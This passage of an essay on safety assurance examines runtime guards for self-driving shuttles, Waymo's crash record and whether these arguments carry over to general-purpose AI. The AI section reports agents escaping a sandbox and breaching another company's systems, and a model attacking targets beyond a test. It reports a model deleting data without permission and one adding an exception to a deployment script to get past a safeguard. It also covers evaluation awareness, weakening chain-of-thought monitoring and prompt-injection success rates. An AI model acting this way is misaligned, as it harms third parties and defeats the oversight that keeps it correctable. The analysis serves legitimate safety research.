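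Ten collision-free runs alone are weak evidence, so the safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work, the lane detection is correct, and obstacles are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues think these assumptions fit motorways with separate carriageways, and they leave crossing traffic as an open problem. The proof therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The shuttle's guard could assume that anyone near the kerb might step out, but it would then have to limit the shuttle to about 13 mph to stop within five metres.

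The lane-detection assumption also makes Synergistic Simplex riskier than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, according to the paper's analysis. Suppose a lane error alone causes an unsafe action 10 per cent of the time, an unguarded obstacle error always does, and a lane error makes the guard fail half the time. If both errors occur, the chance of an unsafe action is 10 per cent with Perception Simplex and 55 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. The two learned functions are independent in that neither uses the other's results, but both use the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or heavy rain could cause both to fail.

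### Needless braking

A guard with little information about its surroundings tends to intervene too often. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider automatic emergency braking, which American regulators decided in 2024 to require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. They think strong assurance is feasible for such a system within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. But the system may brake because of a false alarm or because it lacks the information that the main system is about to steer away. It may also brake hard where slowing slightly a few seconds earlier would have been enough, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. By the earlier calculation for false alarms, one needless stop every 100 hours could use up the shuttle's entire safety target.

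The main system also has to account for how the guard behaves. It may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe but have to choose a worse one because the first would trigger the brakes. Engineers therefore have to design the two together but keep them different enough for the safety argument to hold.

Nuclear power stations handle a similar problem in layers. A control system runs the plant. If it lets conditions drift, a limitation system brings them back while the plant keeps operating. If that fails too, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that only the shutdown system guarantees the required safety. The limitation system is there because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and it almost certainly makes them less frequent.

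Suppose conditions would leave the safe range once a year without the limitation system, and the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Without the limitation system, the plant would have a dangerous failure about once in 1,000 years. If the limitation system handles nine out of ten cases, and the remaining cases are no harder for the shutdown system, dangerous failures drop to about once in 10,000 years. An assessor who takes no credit for the limitation system can still claim one in 1,000 years.

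Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars, with a second learned system between the primary and the emergency braking system. In their example, the primary identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard. The middle system, which also can't identify the object, changes lanes early as a precaution. Its developers only have to show that it makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, which they can do by counting stops, because these are far more common than fatal accidents. But the middle system can't prevent a stop caused by a false radar echo.

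### When braking is the wrong answer

Many accidents are not forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side impacts at intersections. They mention a more hopeful view, that a guard acting at the last second needs only a few responses, essentially braking or swerving, however many ways there are to get into trouble, but such a guard would still have to detect the trouble and choose the right response.

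Stopping can create hazards too. A shuttle that halts on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. In the Cruise accident, the taxi dragged the pedestrian for several yards after she had gone under its wheels. A guard that only detects obstacles ahead could not have prevented the dragging.

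An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state. Littlewood and Rushby's basic case requires that either channel can make the system safe by itself, so the fallback would have to keep flying until it could land. This is possible in principle, and Burns and Littlewood propose a similar design for systems such as computerised flight controls, in which a simple channel performs only the critical calculations and a second channel performs all the functions. But a channel that can fly an aircraft is much more complex than a comparison with a fence, so an assessor has less reason to believe it has no faults. If it also needed a camera and a neural network to find the runway, the design would again depend on learned perception.

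### Making the task easier

Engineers can also restrict the operational design domain until a simple guard can handle it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On an open highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could slow the vehicle instead of stopping it.

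A detector then has to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without machine learning, or with a learned component that engineers can credibly trust, although they say in their 2024 paper that the detector will probably need machine learning. The assurance argument also grows with every part. If four guards and a detector each have a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.5 per cent. The shuttle needs a total of 0.01 per cent, so each part could have only a 0.002 per cent chance.

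A separate track avoids most of these complications, because it reduces the number of conflicts. On the open road, the shuttle has one conflict an hour, and a guard with a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault leaves it 100 times above its target. If fences and platform doors cut conflicts to one in 100 hours, the same detector and guard would give

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour,

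which meets the target. The calculation assumes that the guard can handle the remaining conflicts and that people who climb a fence are no harder to detect than people who cross a street. On a track, engineers can make the first assumption more plausible, because anything between the fences that isn't a shuttle is a reason to stop.

Building the track and keeping it clear costs money, and the shuttle is less useful because it can no longer take passengers to their doors. Lower speeds and fixed routes have similar drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering such changes when engineers first decide how a system will operate. At that stage, the operator can still ask whether the service needs to share the road with pedestrians.

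## Does the argument carry over to general-purpose AI?

The shuttle's detector performs one task. A large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis or write a program. An agent is a system in which such a model also acts, for example by running commands on a computer or buying things online. The argument for surrounding an unreliable component with guards depends on engineers knowing what could go wrong, how people will use the system, and what a guard should do in an emergency. With general-purpose AI, engineers often don't know these things.

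### Hazards without a fixed function

Hazard analysis starts from what a system does and where it is used. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the maker of a general-purpose model usually knows neither, so the companies that build applications on the model have to do this work. Yet *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, leaves those companies out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context of use, but a general-purpose model has no single context of use.

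Some hazards also arise when the model makes no errors. If someone asks how to make a biological weapon, an accurate answer is more dangerous than a wrong one. If engineers counted errors, as they do for the pedestrian detector, they would record the accurate answer as a success.

Developers can discover hazards by using a model cautiously. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, and restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn about small harms, but developers need to identify catastrophic hazards before they cause any harm.

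Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing a method from nuclear engineering, where designers define the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. They admit that it may be hard to list enough such events for AI. They also want developers to analyse representative applications in detail. Such analysis can work when the application's function is known. They cite an analysis of two systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for criminal justice, which found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

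### No settled operational profile or safe state

The wording of an instruction can change a model's failure rate about thirtyfold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model, released that September, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Calculating one overall rate would require knowing how often users write each kind of instruction. The institute also warns that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, so it might behave differently in real ones.

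OpenAI tried to approximate real use by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour by Astra, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of them. It flagged no cases in the worst category, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. The zero-failure bound would therefore support a rate below 3/54,218 for that category, or about one in 18,000 tasks. If agents performed a million tasks a day, that would allow about 55 such cases daily.

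Even this bound assumes that the monitor detects every case and that the replayed tasks resemble future ones. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original traffic. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

A guard also needs a safe action to take when it detects a problem. The shuttle can usually brake, but a chatbot that refuses to answer may harm someone who urgently needs medical advice, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave neither copy usable. Stopping also takes time. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command, but this doesn't undo what the models have already done.

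### When someone searches for the failures

A vandal has to stand at the roadside to fool the shuttle's camera, but anyone with an internet connection can try thousands of prompts on a chatbot, which undermines the usual meaning of a failure rate.

Pai's formula for the probability of a wrong output, Σ W(x) · P(x), weights each input by how often it occurs in use. An attacker chooses the input, so the relevant quantity is

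failure probability under attack = the largest W(x) among the inputs the attacker can find.

For a model whose answers vary from run to run, W(x) is the probability that it fails on input x. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a billion in ordinary use. An attacker who finds a prompt that always produces a dangerous answer can send it repeatedly. The one-in-a-billion rate is still correct for ordinary use, but it doesn't limit the failure rate under attack.

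Bloomfield and Rushby argue that training a model to suppress harmful outputs is bound to be imperfect because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects. One such defect hardly matters to ordinary users, but it is enough for an attacker.

Testers therefore report how hard they tried to make a system fail. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. The instructions try to make the agent do something harmful, such as stealing data. With safeguards enabled, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

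An 8.5 per cent success rate after 15 attempts is compatible with very different rates after 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 per cent, and 100 attempts would succeed about 45 per cent of the time. If 8.5 per cent of the scenarios were vulnerable and the rest completely secure, the rate would stay at 8.5 per cent.

Astra's published results vary widely with the test:

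| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of employees' coding tasks | A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour | 0.063% of tasks |
| Deliberately difficult office tasks, with the default rules on asking for approval | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 3.0% |
| Hidden instructions, up to 15 attempts | The agent took a harmful action | 8.5% |
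| Simulated hacking exercises, internet access not mentioned | The agent attacked targets outside the exercise | 12% of runs |

These rates count different failures, so their ratios don't measure the effect of an attacker. But they show why a low failure rate on ordinary tasks is not enough for a safety case that must cover hostile users.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative

Bloomfield and Rushby would have much of the assurance come from outside the model. If a company restricts a model to a specific function, such as planning deliveries, its engineers can identify the hazards and decide how reliable the system has to be. They can then look for outputs that are hard to produce but easy to check. A model might plan the rounds of 40 vans while an ordinary program checks that every parcel appears once, no van is overloaded and no driver works too long. A plan that passes may be inefficient,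 but it can't break those rules unless the program is faulty.

Other outputs have no such test. For example, nobody can write a program that decides whether a letter to a grieving customer is tactful. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking will often need more AI, and suggest running several instances with slightly different inputs to detect problems such as bias. A bank, for instance, could change only the name on a loan application and see whether the answer changes. Because networks tend to share errors, Bloomfield and Rushby would surround learned checkers with simpler or different guards, ending with conventionally engineered ones.

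Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend resilience, which means preparing to recover from failures that get through. Recovery is possible for a deleted file that was backed up, but not for a leaked secret. They therefore don't rely on recovery for irreversible or existential harms, and would instead use resilience techniques to detect near misses early.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main complaint is that people who warn of extreme risks often propose weak assurance against them. They argue that extreme risks call for failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per hour, but that developers rely on methods that give very low confidence, such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. In 2024, they found that the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined proposed adjusting the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse", and did not mention guards or defence in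 depth.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the existential threats remote. They wrote in October 2025 that current technology was a long way from real intelligence, and called the focus on such threats a distraction. That is a separate argument, and recent developments may be weakening it. OpenAI now rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the threats are less remote than Bloomfield and Rushby think, the weak assurance they criticize is a more serious problem.

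### What OpenAI relies on

The complaint that developers ignore defence in depth no longer applies to at least one company, OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to restrict their access, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the layers of defence the company has strengthened since then. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and on isolation, including a network cut off from the internet.

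A deployed model needs more access to be useful, so after deployment OpenAI relies more on alignment (training the model to act as people intend), along with controls on the system around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by Astra and monitoring an additional layer. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, and it places the most trust in the learned component when that component can do the most damage.

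The monitors are mostly learned as well. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes small classifiers that scan a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent that examines suspicious cases. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers do not flag, which gives a rough estimate of how many problems they miss. If the reviewing model finds three real problems in the sample, the classifiers have probably missed about 60. The estimate leaves out any problems that the reviewing model also misses.

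Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses an estimated 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors. To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging for harms that develop slowly. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, and one success on a known case is weak evidence that the system would catch new ones.

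Part of the monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI reports that this reasoning has become less informative. Astra's contains evidence of misbehaviour less often than its predecessor's did, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. The concern that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection. Still, OpenAI expects that if the trend continues, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

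OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. This resembles the driving simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, in which the safest controller had the least effective monitor. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed that the first industry-wide limit on more capable systems should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Someone would have to decide how much coverage counts as reliable and how a developer could prove it.

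The *Safety overview* compares Astra with its predecessor but states no failure rate. The system card gives many measured rates, but OpenAI warns there that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and leave out deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

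### Narrow interfaces

The case for an external guard still holds when a model can act only through a narrow interface that ordinary software controls. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the model's only power is to request a refund by giving an order number and an amount. A short program pays the refund only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid minus earlier refunds, and the day's total refunds stay below £5,000.

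The shop can't lose more than £5,000 a day in refunds, whatever an attacker types, provided the program is correct and the model cannot alter it. The program never reads the conversation, so clever wording has no effect on it. Establishing this limit doesn't require knowing the model's failure rate or the operational profile. The system also has a safe state, because the program can decline the payment and leave the request for an employee.

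An attacker weakens Littlewood and Rushby's bound, p · g, where p is the probability that the primary fails and g is the probability that the guard has a fault. If the attacker can make the model fail at will, p is 1 and the bound is g, so the shop's confidence rests entirely on the guard. At the lowest defect density Ladkin knew of, a 100-line program would have about a 99.6 per cent chance of having no defects.

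A fault in this guard is also more dangerous than one in the shuttle's, because an attacker or a capable agent may search for it. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a mistake in the network's configuration. Isolation on that scale depends on far more software and settings than a 100-line program, so showing that it has no faults is much harder.

The guarantee covers only refunds. The model could still give a customer false information about a warranty, and the program would not detect it. A conventional sandbox can restrict which files a general coding agent changes, but it can't check whether a permitted change is wise. OpenAI's Codex can pass certain commands that run outside the sandbox to a second model for review, which brings back the problem of trusting a learned component.

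The agent must also be unable to change the rules. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to deploy unreviewed code, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the program. Astra added an exception to the deployment script and then tried to use it. To prevent this, a guard would have had to enforce the rule somewhere Astra had no permission to edit.

As with the shuttle's separate track, the shop gives up flexibility to make its guard simpler. Each new action the model is allowed to take needs its own check. If the model could also change delivery addresses, an attacker might have another customer's parcel sent to himself, and a check on refunds would not catch it.

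## What evidence would settle the question?

A short program can cap an online shop's refunds whatever the shop's language model does, but it can't determine whether the road ahead of a car is clear. Engineers who believe that a vehicle can be safe even if its neural network is unreliable therefore need evidence from real driving. Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, has the largest public record. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten American cities.

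### What has Waymo's fleet shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts any crash in which its vehicle made contact with something else, whoever was at fault.

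The counts below follow from Waymo's published figures. The 95 per cent intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and treat the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
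| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The injury comparison depends on an uncertain correction. Human drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, so a few missing reports could noticeably change the figure for serious injuries. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower that reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

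Infobae's objection that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year matters less than it seems. Using an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes, Waymo shows that the uncertainty interval hardly changes once the human sample exceeds 100 million miles, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the few crashes in the smaller group.

In a peer-reviewed paper, Waymo (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to the first 56.7 million miles. It reported 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. These figures have barely changed since, although mileage has grown almost fivefold.

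The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contacts by automated vehicles, but human drivers rarely report theirs. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. On this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

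The result varies by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco figure.

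Teoh and colleagues' study is a preprint, and its central judgement is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data. The good results therefore come from a company that chose to publish its mileage, and they provide little evidence about its competitors. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

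### How much does the mileage show about deaths?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet does no worse takes

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

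without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, they would need 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has now almost reached the smaller figure, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. A fair comparison with the human death rate has to include these deaths, even though the taxis did not cause them, because the human rate also includes crashes that involved blameless drivers.

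With at least two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is at least 23 per billion miles, compared with a human rate of 10.9. Even with no deaths, the bound would be 11. The mileage therefore can't yet show that Waymo's taxis are less deadly than the average American driver. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries.

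Bloomfield and Rushby's first target for self-driving cars, one death per billion miles, is much further away. Confirming it takes 3 billion miles without a death. Waymo's total rose by about 50 million miles in its latest quarter, and at that pace 3 billion more miles would take 15 years. At 30 mph, Waymo's existing mileage amounts to 9 million hours, which without a death would support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 33 times the shuttle's target.

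The drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate plausible. If deaths fell as steeply, the rate would be about 0.5 per billion miles. But at that rate, the chance of two deaths in Waymo's mileage would have been only about 1 per cent, so deaths have probably fallen less steeply. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But these were crashes that human drivers had caused or failed to avoid. An automated car might kill people in ways that human drivers rarely do, which neither the reconstructions nor the ratio between injuries and deaths would reveal.

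### What can the record not separate?

A crash rate describes the whole service, which is what passengers and pedestrians care about. This supports the view that a system can be safe even if its learned part isn't. But the rate doesn't show which part prevented a crash. A near-miss with a cyclist affects the rate in the same way whether the learned detector detected him or a backup system braked for him. To tell these cases apart, Waymo would have to replay each conflict without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did in a simulator.

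When a vehicle meets something unusual, it can also ask a remote employee for more information, and Waymo says this service is part of why it can expand safely. If staff resolved one situation every 10,000 miles that would otherwise have led to a crash, they would have prevented 27,000 crashes over the whole record. The real number may be close to zero, but no one can determine it from the crash statistics.

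The comparison also depends on where the taxis drive. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and Waymo excludes its limited freeway mileage. It adjusts the human rate for location but not for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage in that detail.

Finally, no single version of the software drove 271 million miles. Waymo pools all its releases and points out that researchers also pool several manufacturers' products when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring past benefits, but it provides weaker evidence about the next release. If the current version had driven all of the latest 50 million miles without a death, its own record would support an upper bound of only 60 deaths per billion miles. If a new version came out every month, the bound for each would be about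 180.

### What did Cruise and the school buses reveal?

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, for which pulling over would have been the right response.

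Cruise estimated in its recall notice that, without a software change, a similar accident could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of driving that far without such an accident is between 61 and 95 per cent, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the fault didn't exist. The accident also happened during a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe, and a test of how often the taxi avoids pedestrians would not have covered what it does after hitting one. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and the fatal Uber crash in Arizona were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

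In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The school district in Austin reported around 20 cases, some of them after Waymo had changed the software. Nobody was hurt, though a taxi could have hit a child stepping out from behind a bus. Because there were no injuries, the incidents do not appear in Waymo's injury statistics, which put its rate in Austin 84 per cent below the rate for human drivers.

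Developers can also act before anybody is hurt. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its taxis handle construction zones. Federal data listed no incidents of this kind in Phoenix, so a company that looked only at its crash rate would have had no reason to stop.

### Is "safer than a human driver" the right test?

Supporters of the human standard argue that every alternative to an automated taxi also carries risk. In its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. A taxi that replaces a more dangerous driver makes the road safer even if nobody can show that it meets an engineering target.

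Testing against the human standard also takes much less data. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet does better. A test based on deaths is feasible too. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is one-fifth of the human rate, or about 2.2 per billion miles. Over 600 million miles, it would have an 85 per cent chance of recording no more than two deaths, which would show with 95 per cent confidence that it beats the human rate. At Waymo's current pace, driving that far takes three years. The same fleet could never properly demonstrate a rate of one death per billion miles, because its true rate is more than twice that.

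Critics think the human standard is too low because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety equipment. Automatic emergency braking can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, though Infobae reports the view that it does. Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404.

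The age of the cars also explains little of the difference. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 per cent fewer than those from 2018 to 2021. Nobody has made an equally direct comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo compares its software with a model of such a driver in simulated conflicts, but the result depends on how it models the driver.

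An average can also hide who is at risk. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases. A fleet that halved total deaths but doubled deaths among children near school buses would pass a test based on the average, but few parents would accept it.

Human drivers also make their mistakes separately, whereas one faulty software update can affect all of Waymo's taxis overnight. Last year's average crash rate can't rule out such a failure. Waymo itself does not claim that its crash statistics prove its taxis are "safe enough". It uses a separate set of criteria and a safety case to decide whether to release new software.

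The human standard is also of limited use outside road traffic. A new flight controller would replace conventional software that has an excellent service record, so showing that it flies better than an average pilot would not justify installing it.

### Can each period of safe driving justify the next?

A developer can start with a few vehicles and expand the fleet only as long as they have no accidents, instead of proving the fleet's lifetime safety before the first journey. Each safe period is then evidence that the next, longer one will be safe. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), by Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, analyses this cautious approach.

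Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that a vehicle has no dangerous fault, and it then drives a million miles safely. By the worst-case formula for conservative Bayesian inference, it has at least a 98.7 per cent chance of driving another million safely. If it does, it can attempt two million more, and ten such doublings take it to about a billion miles. The total risk is at most the original 5 per cent, rather than the 13 per cent found by adding the worst-case risks of the ten stages, because a vehicle without a fault never fails.

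Nobody can justify the 95 per cent prior belief for a learned component. Without a prior belief, we have to rely on Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a failure-free record. If a type of accident has never happened in Waymo's 271 million miles, the rule gives an 84 per cent chance that it won't happen in the next 50 million. A developer who wanted a 95 per cent chance of avoiding it could plan only 14 million miles ahead, which Waymo drives in less than a month.

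Koopman objects to staged deployment because the first people exposed to the vehicles bear more risk than later ones. Early passengers, and pedestrians who haven't agreed to the risk, are exposed when there is the least evidence that the vehicles are safe, and their safe journeys provide the evidence that protects everyone else.

An older model by Bishop and Robin Bloomfield (1996) shows both the benefit and the unfairness. It assumes that a system starts with N faults and that engineers repair each one perfectly after its first failure. A fault that causes a failure every 1/λ miles on average has a chance of e^(−λT) of remaining undiscovered after T miles. It therefore adds λ · e^(−λT) to the expected failure rate. This is greatest when λ = 1/T, so whatever the individual faults are like,

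expected failure rate after T miles ≤ N / (e · T).

With ten initial faults and Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the model's upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 failures per billion miles. Lowering it to one per billion would take 3.7 billion miles. The model doesn't extrapolate a curve, unlike the growth models that Butler and Finelli tried, but it needs a credible limit on N, the number of initial faults. Retraining also breaks the assumption that repairs add no new faults, and Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses shows that repairs don't always work.

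If each of the ten faults caused an accident once in 100 million miles, the fleet would have about 6.3 accidents in its first 100 million miles, 2.3 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Early users would suffer most of the harm even if the process worked perfectly.

Delaying deployment can also harm people. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled several deployment schedules and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument depends on knowing that the early cars are slightly safer, which is hard to establish before they have driven very far. Safety drivers, low speeds and simple routes can reduce the risk to the first users, but a record from these conditions supports only a limited claim about harder ones.

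### Coverage and joint misses

Engineers need more than additional mileage to decide whether they can justify trust in a design with an unreliable network. They also need to know whether the figures in the safety argument hold when the software or the surroundings change. Several measurements could test this, often with fewer miles than a direct test of the death rate would need.

A developer could remeasure the guard's coverage after every retraining. About 150 dangerous failures from each version would usually be enough to distinguish coverage of 75 per cent from 60 per cent, roughly the difference in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations. If coverage stayed steady through ten retrainings, engineers could more credibly reuse the figure for the next version, which would favour the systems argument. If coverage kept falling as the network improved, that would favour the sceptics, who doubt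 that anyone can assess the network and the guard separately. Every release would then need a new justification, though the guard might still be worth having.

Coverage counts accidents averted, so a monitor can try to predict accidents directly instead of wrong outputs. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, do this for a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of the centre line. They define

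y = |actual distance from the centre line| − 5 metres.

The aircraft breaks the rule when y reaches zero. The monitor forecasts y from the network's recent outputs, past values of y and the surroundings, and raises an alarm based on the pessimistic end of the forecast. Coverage is the share of departures that the alarm prevents, and an alarm counts only if it leaves enough time to react. The forecaster is also a neural network, so its coverage also needs checking after retraining.

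Developers who rely on two channels could count how often both miss the same person. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 4,000 runs 12 hours a day and, like the shuttle, has one pedestrian conflict an hour. The fleet has 17.5 million conflicts a year. If each channel misses 1 person in 10,000 and the misses are independent, the fleet should have about one joint miss in six years. If joint misses are 100 times as frequent, it should have about 18 a year.

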